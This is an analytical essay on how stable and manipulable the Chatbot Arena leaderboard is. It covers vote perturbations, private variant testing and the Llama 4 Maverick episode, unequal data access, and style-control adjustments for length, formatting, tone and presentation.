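The percentages in these studies can also mislead, because they depend on which votes are included in the total. By the same approximation, removing around 90 of Carbon's wins would erase its 7-point lead in November 2026. That is 2% of Carbon's own battles, but only 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes on the leaderboard. Most of those votes compare other models and provide little information about Carbon. Adding more of them would shrink the second percentage and make the leaderboard look more fragile, without changing the uncertainty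 about Carbon's lead much.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method from removing votes to adding and reversing them. On the same Arena data, they changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, adding nine or reversing three. They needed more removals than Huang and colleagues did, with 179 against 18 on a web-development dataset. The counts evidently depend on details of the method, so I read them as rough indications.

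Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a harder test, in which the challenger's whole interval had to end up above the other model's. Averaged over their datasets, this took 13 times as many changes. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, for instance, the number of removals rose from two to 19. Thirty well-chosen reversals changed the order of fewer than 1% of all pairs of models, and thirty random ones again had almost no effect.

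Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. If the Bradley–Terry model fitted the data perfectly and votes were unlimited, removing one AI model would not change the order of the others.

### Careless and dishonest votes

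Some people vote without reading the answers. If they choose at random, they pull every win rate towards 50%. A model that attentive voters prefer 60% of the time wins only 59% of its battles if a tenth of the votes are random, and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. When careless votes fall evenly on all models, they shrink the rating gaps and add noise without favouring any model. Models may swap places if their ratings are close, but should otherwise keep their order.

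In a case study from *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025), replacing 10% of the votes with random labels moved two models by up to five ranks, according to Huang and colleagues. A move of five ranks can reflect a small difference in score, since sixth and eleventh place were only 6 points apart on the November 2026 leaderboard. Deliberately dishonest votes are more dangerous than careless ones because they can all push in the same direction, and several research groups have shown that they can change the top rankings.

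## How much do private testing and tuning for Arena raise a published rating?

A developer can raise its Arena rating without any dishonest votes by entering several versions of a model under aliases and releasing the one that scores best. Arena permits this and calls it pre-release testing. The winning version usually scores higher than a typical one, partly because it was lucky with its votes (the winner's curse) and partly because visitors prefer it. The gain from luck fades as new votes come in, but the gain from visitors' preference remains. Much of the argument about private testing has been about how large each gain is.

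### The hidden models

Singh, Nan and colleagues drew wide attention to the practice with *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the end of April 2025. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena, and they disclose this. They had noticed that one of Cohere's open models was getting fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several private variants.

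Arena leaves private variants out of the battle records it publishes, so Singh and colleagues wrote a script to look for them. It took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In each battle, the script asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes when a response reveals a model's name, so this shouldn't have affected the ratings. For their other findings, they combined about 2 million battle records with Arena's leaderboard snapshots, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

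*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private model variants from Meta on the main text leaderboard shortly before the company released Llama 4. It found 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image chats.

The count relies on the models' descriptions of themselves, which aren't always reliable. For example, two of Nvidia's test models gave their name as Llama Nemotron because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama. Seven of Meta's 27 variants (unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7) identified themselves only one to four times each. Still, Arena didn't dispute this number, though it disputed many other claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It's less certain how many of the 27 were competing for the same release, because Llama 4 came in more than one size and some variants may have been candidates for different models. The paper's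 abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference no longer names Meta and refers only to one provider that tested 27 variants and then released a model in second place.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice predates their data. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o passed it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook first place on the 21st. The researchers argue that Google could hardly have developed a second model in a week, so it must have been testing several at once. That seems likely, but we can't tell from this how much the testing raised the ratings.

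### The expected gain from picking the best

Suppose a developer tests N variants. Their true ratings differ from one another with some standard deviation, the true spread. Each observed score also contains sampling noise, which is about 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The two combine into the spread of the observed scores:

s = √( true spread² + noise² )

The best score will beat the average by

expected gain = c(N) × s

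where c(N) is the expected value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It can be calculated as

c(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The expression after the first x is the density of the highest draw, because any of the N draws can land at x and the other N − 1 must fall below it. The result is 0.56 for two variants, about 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

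A high score is partly strength and partly luck, and on average the two contribute in proportion to their variances. This splits the gain:

part that persists = c(N) × true spread² / s

part that fades = c(N) × noise² / s

If 27 variants have a true spread of 15 points and noise of 6.3, their observed scores have a spread of 16.3, and the highest-scoring one looks about 33 points better than the average variant. About 28 of those points are real and 5 are luck. The true spread of 15 is an assumption, since Arena doesn't publish the scores of private variants. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of variants, and for identical copies, whose scores differ only by luck.

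| Variants tested | Gain from identical copies | Gain with a true spread of 15 | Part that persists | Part that fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 27 | 13 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 50 | 14 | 37 | 31 | 6 |

Each extra variant adds less than the one before. Going from one variant to ten adds 25 points, but going from 27 to 50 adds only 4 more. Fewer votes per variant make the scores noisier, so the developer picks a worse variant on average and gets a more inflated rating for it. If each of the 27 variants had only 1,000 votes, the noise would be 11 points and the winner would look 37 points better than average, but only 24 of those points would persist.

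If Arena discarded the test votes at release, the published rating would start without the bias from lucky test votes. If Arena keeps them, that bias shrinks gradually as new votes come in. For example, a model that gained 5 points by luck over 3,000 test votes would still be rated about 3 points too high after 2,000 new votes, because the test votes would make up three-fifths of the total. After 27,000 new votes, the excess would be half a point.

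The calculation assumes that the variants are independent draws from a normal distribution. Real variants often come from the same training run, which would reduce the true spread between them. But a developer that tests in several rounds can learn from one round what to change in the next, and could do better than the formula predicts.

The comparison with an average variant probably also overstates what Arena adds. A developer without access to private testing would choose a variant using its own tests rather than at random, and those tests presumably correlate with what Arena's visitors like. If the correlation between its tests and the true Arena ratings were 0.5, picking the best of the 27 on its own tests would already give it 15 of the lasting 28 points, so private testing would add about 13.

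### Who was right about the size?

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation but report the result inconsistently. Even in the version of 12 May 2025, a summary box gives an increase of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20.

Under the formula, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a spread of 65 points in the observed scores. Noise alone would be that large only if each variant had fewer than 30 votes, so nearly all of the spread would have to come from real differences between variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of 27. At 3,000 votes, that means a true spread of about 26 points, which is high but not absurd. The 100-point figure looks like an error left in after revision.

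In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from normal distributions instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, and that the result depended entirely on the variance the researchers had chosen. The May text describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the first objection doesn't seem to apply to it. The second is fair, because such a simulation can produce a gain of any size if the variants differ enough, and Singh and colleagues report real Arena scores for only one pair of differing variants.

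Arena then ran its own simulation with 50 identical submissions, starting from real Arena data. The gain was about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and Arena expects it to shrink towards zero as fresh votes arrive. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it replaces c(N) with √(2 ln N), a common approximation that is about a quarter too high for 50 variants. The exact value gives 14 points. Including ties, at the rate Chen and colleagues found in Arena's older battles, lowers the expected gain to 11. The two sides' estimates for identical copies therefore roughly agree once the approximation is corrected and ties are included.

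They disagreed about whether the gain from choosing among variants that really differ counts as bias. Arena's 11 points can't settle that question, because they come from identical copies, which don't differ in true strength. *Feedback on Figure 7* accuses Singh and colleagues of confusing luck with the choice of a better model, and adds that helping developers choose is "part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues count the lasting gain from choosing a better model as bias too, because a company that tests many variants has an advantage over one that submits a single model.

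Whether the lasting gain is a problem depends on how the rating is used. It isn't a problem for someone choosing a chatbot, because a model that Arena's visitors prefer should have a higher rating, however many variants the company tested. But it should matter to someone comparing AI companies. A company whose average variant is 20 points worse than a rival's only submission could test 27 variants and, in the example above, release a model that visitors prefer to the rival's by 8 points. Both ratings would be correct, but the difference between them would depend more on how many variants each company tested than on whose methods are better.

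Selection also affects how ratings show progress over time. A company that goes from testing one variant to testing 27 gets a one-time rise of about 28 lasting points, with no improvement in its average variant. If it tests 27 variants for every later release, selection raises all those ratings by roughly the same amount and doesn't affect the differences between them.

### Two trials on the real site

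In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tested the effect of selection on Arena itself, using Cohere's image-reading models. They submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different aliases without telling Arena that the copies were identical. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
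|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

Chance alone could explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies. Intervals that wide imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the gap, so two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Arena, whose reply gives the lower score as 1,054, also attributed the gap to chance and complained that the researchers had left out the intervals. Arena is right that the trial doesn't reveal a fault in the ratings. The trial does show how selection works, because a developer could have published the 1,069 and withdrawn the other score. On average, though, choosing the higher-scoring of two such copies would raise the published score by only about 6 points.

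The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance. Its standard error is about 17, so a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time if the versions were equally good. The true difference could still be anywhere from a few points to more than 70. Singh and colleagues also say they show "the extreme ends of the scores", and if they chose these two scores from a larger set, the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

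Taken at face value, the pair gives a crude estimate of the true spread. Half the squared gap is 722, and subtracting the part expected from noise leaves about 570, the square of 24 points. That's close to the 26 points needed for a gain of 50 from 20 variants, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because an estimate from one pair of models can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Still, it suggests that real differences between candidates can be much larger than the noise, in which case most of the gain from private testing would persist.

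### Entering several copies in public

Fresh votes don't remove every advantage of having many entries. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation in which a developer releases all its copies of a model and benefits from whichever ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

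Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains by adding a copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard the developer cares about. The copy also changes the competition by adding new battles, but they showed that this effect is smaller than the benefit of a second chance at first place.

They then treated Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ratings, simulated votes from them, and added one to five copies of each model in turn. Some models rose seven or more places with just one added copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts. The models that benefited most had many others rated close to them, so a few extra points were enough to pass several of them.

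As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance and that Arena cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies of a model and the lower-ranked one gets lucky, its score is reduced to that of the other, so the extra copy gives the developer no advantage. However, if a developer ranks its closed flagship above its open model, an unlucky score for the flagship would also lower the open model's score, so the developer might have a reason to submit a false ranking.

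Hays and colleagues agree with Arena that new votes can solve the problem of luck in private tests, as long as the ranking doesn't use votes from those tests. They assume that the developer releases the same model that appears on the leaderboard, but in April 2025 Meta's leaderboard model was different from the one it released.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched two Llama 4 models early that month, Scout and the larger Maverick. In *Llama 4*, the programmer Willison records that Meta's announcement credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, but the Maverick that people could download was a different model.

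Meta had partly disclosed this. The announcement used the word "experimental", and the model was listed on Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But nothing on the leaderboard explained that the score belonged to a different model from the downloadable one. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many kinds of version and that this one was optimised for chat.

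Arena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the policy wasn't what Arena expected from developers (quoted in Willison, 2025). It promised to update its rules and add the downloadable version to the site. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could see what voters had liked. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons.

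The downloadable Maverick did much worse. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The news site Skila AI puts it in 32nd place, though its article gets the year of the release wrong.

If that rank is about right, luck can't explain the difference. Picking the best of 27 identical copies adds about 13 points. Hays and colleagues note that the top model on Arena in early 2026 won 58% of the time against the 20th, which is a gap of 56 points. The leaderboard may have been more or less crowded in April 2025, but a difference of 30 places was most likely several times larger than the gain from luck. Most of the difference must have come from real differences between the two versions, and according to Arena's statement, the model was customised to optimise for human preference.

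In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* and Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* both quote him. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is consistent with what happened on Arena, though he was describing Meta's benchmarks in general.

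Maverick is an extreme case because Meta released one model and advertised the score of another. A company that tuned a model for Arena and then released that same model wouldn't break any rule. The model's rating would accurately reflect Arena's votes, and new votes wouldn't lower it.

### Who gets Arena's data

Examples of what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they choose make it easier to tune a model for Arena, but companies get very different amounts of this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the prompts Arena sent out, and Google's received 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download, under a licence with some restrictions) together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

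Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about categories, since adding the two groups of open models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Even so, two companies received about as much as all 124 open models together.

The gap arises partly because new and leading models appear in more battles, and partly because each private variant collects its own prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues observed, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. These daily figures come from only 100 to 150 battles, and picking the busiest day exaggerates them, but a tenfold difference is far too large to be chance.

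A developer's access to Arena data also depends on who hosts the model. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, but developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could at the time ask Arena for only 20% of the data on their own models.

Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 single-question conversations sent to Cohere's models through Arena. About a fifth of the prompts in a typical month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting very similar wordings. This much repetition makes last month's prompts a good guide to next month's, although it isn't enough for a model to do well by memorising answers.

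Arena's defence is that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they make more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", because its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. A small lab reading the old rules could easily have missed that this was possible.

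### What training on Arena data does

To measure the benefit of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the mixture of examples. Arena battles made up 0% of the first mixture, 30% of the second and 70% of the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

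Each version then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult questions that Arena's researchers selected from real conversations. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each version also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many school and university subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
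|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly flat. The increase in win rate would correspond to about 200 points on Arena's scale, and three-quarters of those points came with the first 30% of Arena data.

This evidence doesn't justify adding 200 points to anyone's rating. Arena objected that the result isn't direct evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, most of which differ greatly in overall ability. It doesn't show that a model trained to please visitors to Arena gains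 as much with human voters as with GPT-4o. An AI judge may reward the style of Arena answers more or less strongly than people do.

The version with no Arena data also had a lot of room to improve, since it lost three-quarters of its comparisons with a small Llama model. Companies at the top of the leaderboard have trained on chat data for years and would presumably gain much less from more of it.

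The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they may seem, because nobody would expect a short round of training on chats to teach a model law or chemistry. The model may have learned to give answers that people find more useful everywhere, or it may have learned habits that appeal only to Arena's voters. The experiment didn't include a test with human judges and prompts from outside Arena, which could distinguish between the two. It does show that a model can score much higher on Arena-like questions without becoming more knowledgeable.

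Arena said in a statement that The Decoder reported that it is "a positive thing" if private tests and data help developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. This view is reasonable if visitors prefer an answer because it's clearer or more helpful, but less convincing if they prefer it for its emoticons.

### The rules now

Arena has since tightened some of its rules, but it still sets no fixed limit on private testing. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, developers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant gets its own alias and stays until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the variant. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will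 publish the score whatever it is.

Arena's policy reserves only 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena also gives developers conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three, and to permanently publish every score. Arena adopted neither proposal. Publishing just the number of variants behind each release would help, because readers could then look up c(N) and estimate how much luck is likely to have raised the first rating.

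Arena guards against lucky scores mainly by labelling new ones, which warns readers about inflated scores but doesn't correct them. In May 2025 LMArena promised to mark a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena's current "preliminary" label applies more broadly, to any model with votes from before its release, but has a vaguer threshold of "enough" fresh votes.

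The rules now address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score before a model's official launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation) for tests of public models. The October policy no longer mentions this option.

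None of these rules limits tuning, and Arena now earns its money by helping developers tune their models. In September 2025 it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which gives customers detailed analyses of how Arena's users respond to their models. By June 2026 the service's revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), although customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. Some of those customers are companies that Arena ranks, and although their payments don't buy votes, the analyses give them information about what wins votes.

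## How much do length, formatting and tone change a rating?

Arena's visitors tend to prefer long answers and answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024 Arena introduced style control, which removes the average effect of length and formatting on votes. Its main text ratings now include this adjustment.

### The extra terms

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out the method. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for length, headers, bold text and lists:

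P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two AI models. Each z measures how much their answers differ in one feature, and each coefficient g measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next. If Claude beats GPT more often when Claude's answer is longer, that pattern raises the length coefficient rather than Claude's estimated strength.

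LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and counts the headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature it calculates

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

and then normalises the result. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens the ratio is 0.33.

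The meaning of a style coefficient depends on how the style differences are normalised. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes this step as standardising the relative difference, so one unit is one standard deviation of that ratio across battles. The length coefficient of 0.2381 that Arena published in April 2025 is therefore the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation change in the relative difference in length, not the change per token or for an answer twice as long.

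One unit of log-odds equals 173.7 rating points, so a one-standard-deviation advantage in length is worth 0.2381 × 173.7, or 41 points. Between equally strong models, an answer with that advantage would win 56% of the time.

Applying this to an ordinary difference in length also requires the standard deviation, which Arena's posts don't give. If it is 0.3, an answer twice as long as its rival has a relative difference of 1/3, or 1.11 standard deviations, which is worth 46 points. The gain would be 69 points if the standard deviation were 0.2, and 34 points if it were 0.4.

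A model that always wrote twice as much as its opponents would lose about 46 points under style control. Its controlled rating estimates how often people would prefer its answers if both models' answers had the same length and formatting.

### What moved in August 2024

LMSYS fitted the model three times, once with all four features, once with formatting alone and once with length alone. The table gives the coefficients, with rating points per standard deviation in brackets.

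| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (43) | – | 0.267 (46) |
| Lists | 0.031 (5) | 0.111 (19) | – |
| Headers | 0.024 (4) | 0.044 (8) | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 (3) | 0.056 (10) | – |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor. But long answers also tend to contain more lists, and the coefficient for lists more than triples when length is left out of the regression. This overlap makes the effects of length and formatting hard to separate, so the small coefficients for formatting are less certain than they appear.

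The ranks changed as follows, under Arena's old system of shared ranks.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had shared sixth place with much larger ones, fell behind most of them. Llama-3.1-405B's overall rank was the same before and after the full adjustment, although LMSYS's text lists it among the models that rose substantially. It did rise from fourth to third on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first.

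Claude 3 Opus gained far more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though the formatting coefficients are smaller. The effect on a model's rating depends both on the coefficient and on how much the model's responses differ from its opponents' in length or formatting. Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The researchers counted emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. When they added these features to the regression, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

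Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381, the value used in the example above. The coefficients for tone ran from −0.0428 for negative replies to 0.0285 for very positive ones. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero, at −0.0039, so Maverick's many emoji probably did little for its rating by themselves. Its fall more likely reflects the length, formatting and enthusiastic tone of its replies.

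The raw win rates show larger differences. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute this to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them and like it when it does. These percentages aren't adjusted for which model wrote the reply, so if better models also write more positive replies, some of the 64% comes from their ability.

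Voters' style preferences seem to have changed little. The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, although the two regressions include different features. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025, also reports a "fairly stable distribution over time" for the style coefficients.

### Estimates from other data

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard, built into a chat application for registered users. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If an answer's position on the screen makes no difference, the remaining 13% must be ties. Counting those as half-wins gives the longer answer 73.5%, or a lead of about 177 points.

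That figure is unadjusted and reflects a very large difference in length, and some of it comes from better models writing more. In a blog analysis of Arena battles, Liu (2026) estimated the effect of word count without controlling for model strength. The coefficient was 76% smaller among models with similar overall win rates than in the full data. Arena's regression removes this source of error by including a strength for every model.

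Scale's adjustment covers length, formatting and loading time. It moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first. When Scale controlled for formatting alone, OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth. Scale had noticed that o3 often returned plain text through the API. Style control is easiest to justify in a case like this, where a technical setting caused part of the model's low rank.

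Most of these estimates can't separate a preference for length from a preference for correct answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an AI judge, GLM 5.2, score the factual accuracy of every answer in 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. They then estimated the effect of style with accuracy held fixed. For an average user and prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. A perfectly accurate answer beat one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. Large errors mattered more, since an answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 in 73% of cases.

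The longest tenth of answers had at least 1,700 tokens and the shortest tenth at most 81, which suggests that an answer one standard deviation longer than another is about three times as long. Doubling the length would then add around 40 points, close to the 46 in the example above. This is only a rough check because the two statistical models differ in several ways, but it suggests that the assumed standard deviation of 0.3 is reasonable.

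Zilinskas and colleagues studied compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, where one of them works. They analysed about 137,000 votes, accounting for vocabulary, readability and sentence structure as well as length and formatting. Each standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, or 18 points, and each standard deviation of length with 8.3%, or 14 points. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Arena's, because they standardised the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative difference. One of their vocabulary measures also falls automatically as answers get longer, so it probably captures part of the length effect.

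The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Does style control remove real quality?

A longer answer may be better because it covers something the short one left out. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. If the length coefficient includes some of this benefit, style control penalises models for being thorough.

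Fradkin and colleagues show that accuracy doesn't explain the whole preference for length, but they don't show that the rest is merely a taste for long text. They instructed their judge to ignore helpfulness, and it gave full marks to the answer "3" for the cube root of 27. An equally accurate answer that also explains the method could deserve more votes.

Better models seem to win partly through features of this kind. When Fradkin and colleagues added answer features to a simpler version of their statistical model, the association between an AI model's benchmark scores and its appeal to voters fell by about half. Those features include accuracy as well as style, so controlling for style does not account for the whole drop.

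Another test is whether adjusted rankings agree better than raw ones with benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. For 38 models, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are within the margin of error, and the index omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that moved most on the live site. But the comparison does not support the idea that a controlled ranking measures ability with less influence from style.

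Part of the disagreement is about what the adjustment is for. LMSYS calls style a confounder, an outside factor that distorts the comparison. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which had earlier used a similar regression for a benchmark with an AI judge, treats length as a mediator, a route by which the model affects the vote. That seems the better description, because the model determines the length of its own answer. Controlling for style doesn't simply correct the raw rating, but changes what it estimates, from how much people prefer the answers a model actually gives to how much they would prefer them without the differences in length and formatting.

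### One coefficient for everyone

Arena's method applies the same coefficients to every voter, prompt and model, but people's tastes vary widely. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, although both features help slightly on average. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so length divides people less. The near-zero emoji coefficient in Arena's sentiment study may therefore result from strong preferences in both directions cancelling out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that length counted for less with people who had often asked for shorter answers in other conversations.

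The effects of length and formatting also depend on the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time on an average prompt, but 66% on prompts that call for more length. On compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning for coding requests and 6% lower odds for writing tasks. Bold text raised the odds by 30% when visitors voted after one exchange, but by only 7% when they voted after several. Visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may come from the kind of conversation rather than its length.

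An average length coefficient can be wrong for a particular model. A model that writes long answers only when the visitor wants detail gets the same deduction for each one as a model that rambles. The first model should get a smaller deduction because its long answers fit what the visitor wanted. This matters most for a model whose users and prompts differ from the average. Arena reduces that problem by drawing the two models at random.

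### Style that nobody measured

Arena's four style terms don't cover vocabulary, so like any feature missing from the regression, it can still affect the controlled rating. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how many different words an answer uses within a moving window of 50 words. Answers with a one-standard-deviation advantage on this measure had 16.8% higher odds of winning, or 27 rating points, more than for bold text or length in the same regression. Varied vocabulary might reflect better content, such as more specific terms.

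The way text appears on the screen can also affect a rating. Since March 2026, compar:IA has sometimes reused stored answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that a model had already answered, the software randomly either generated a new answer or replayed a stored one. New answers appeared gradually, over a median of about four seconds, while most replays appeared almost at once.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used this random draw to measure the effect. Among votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. The 265 stored texts that had received such votes in both forms won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, a difference of about 200 points on Arena's scale. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect.

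This shows that presentation can change votes substantially while the text stays the same, and that the reasons voters give aren't a reliable guide to what influenced them. It doesn't mean that Arena's ratings are off by 200 points, because a delivery effect cancels out if both answers appear in the same way.

### Correlation and experiment

The style coefficients on Arena, SEAL Showdown and compar:IA are correlations, so they may partly reflect differences between answers other than style. In Scale's regression for SEAL Showdown, users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suggested that people might associate a wait with deeper thought. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied delays on compar:IA that came from congestion at the companies running the models, and so had little to do with the answers themselves. Slower answers won no more often, and the data ruled out a gain of more than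 about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. The two sites have different users, but the simplest explanation is that Scale's slow answers were better in some way its regression missed, and the same could be true of long answers.

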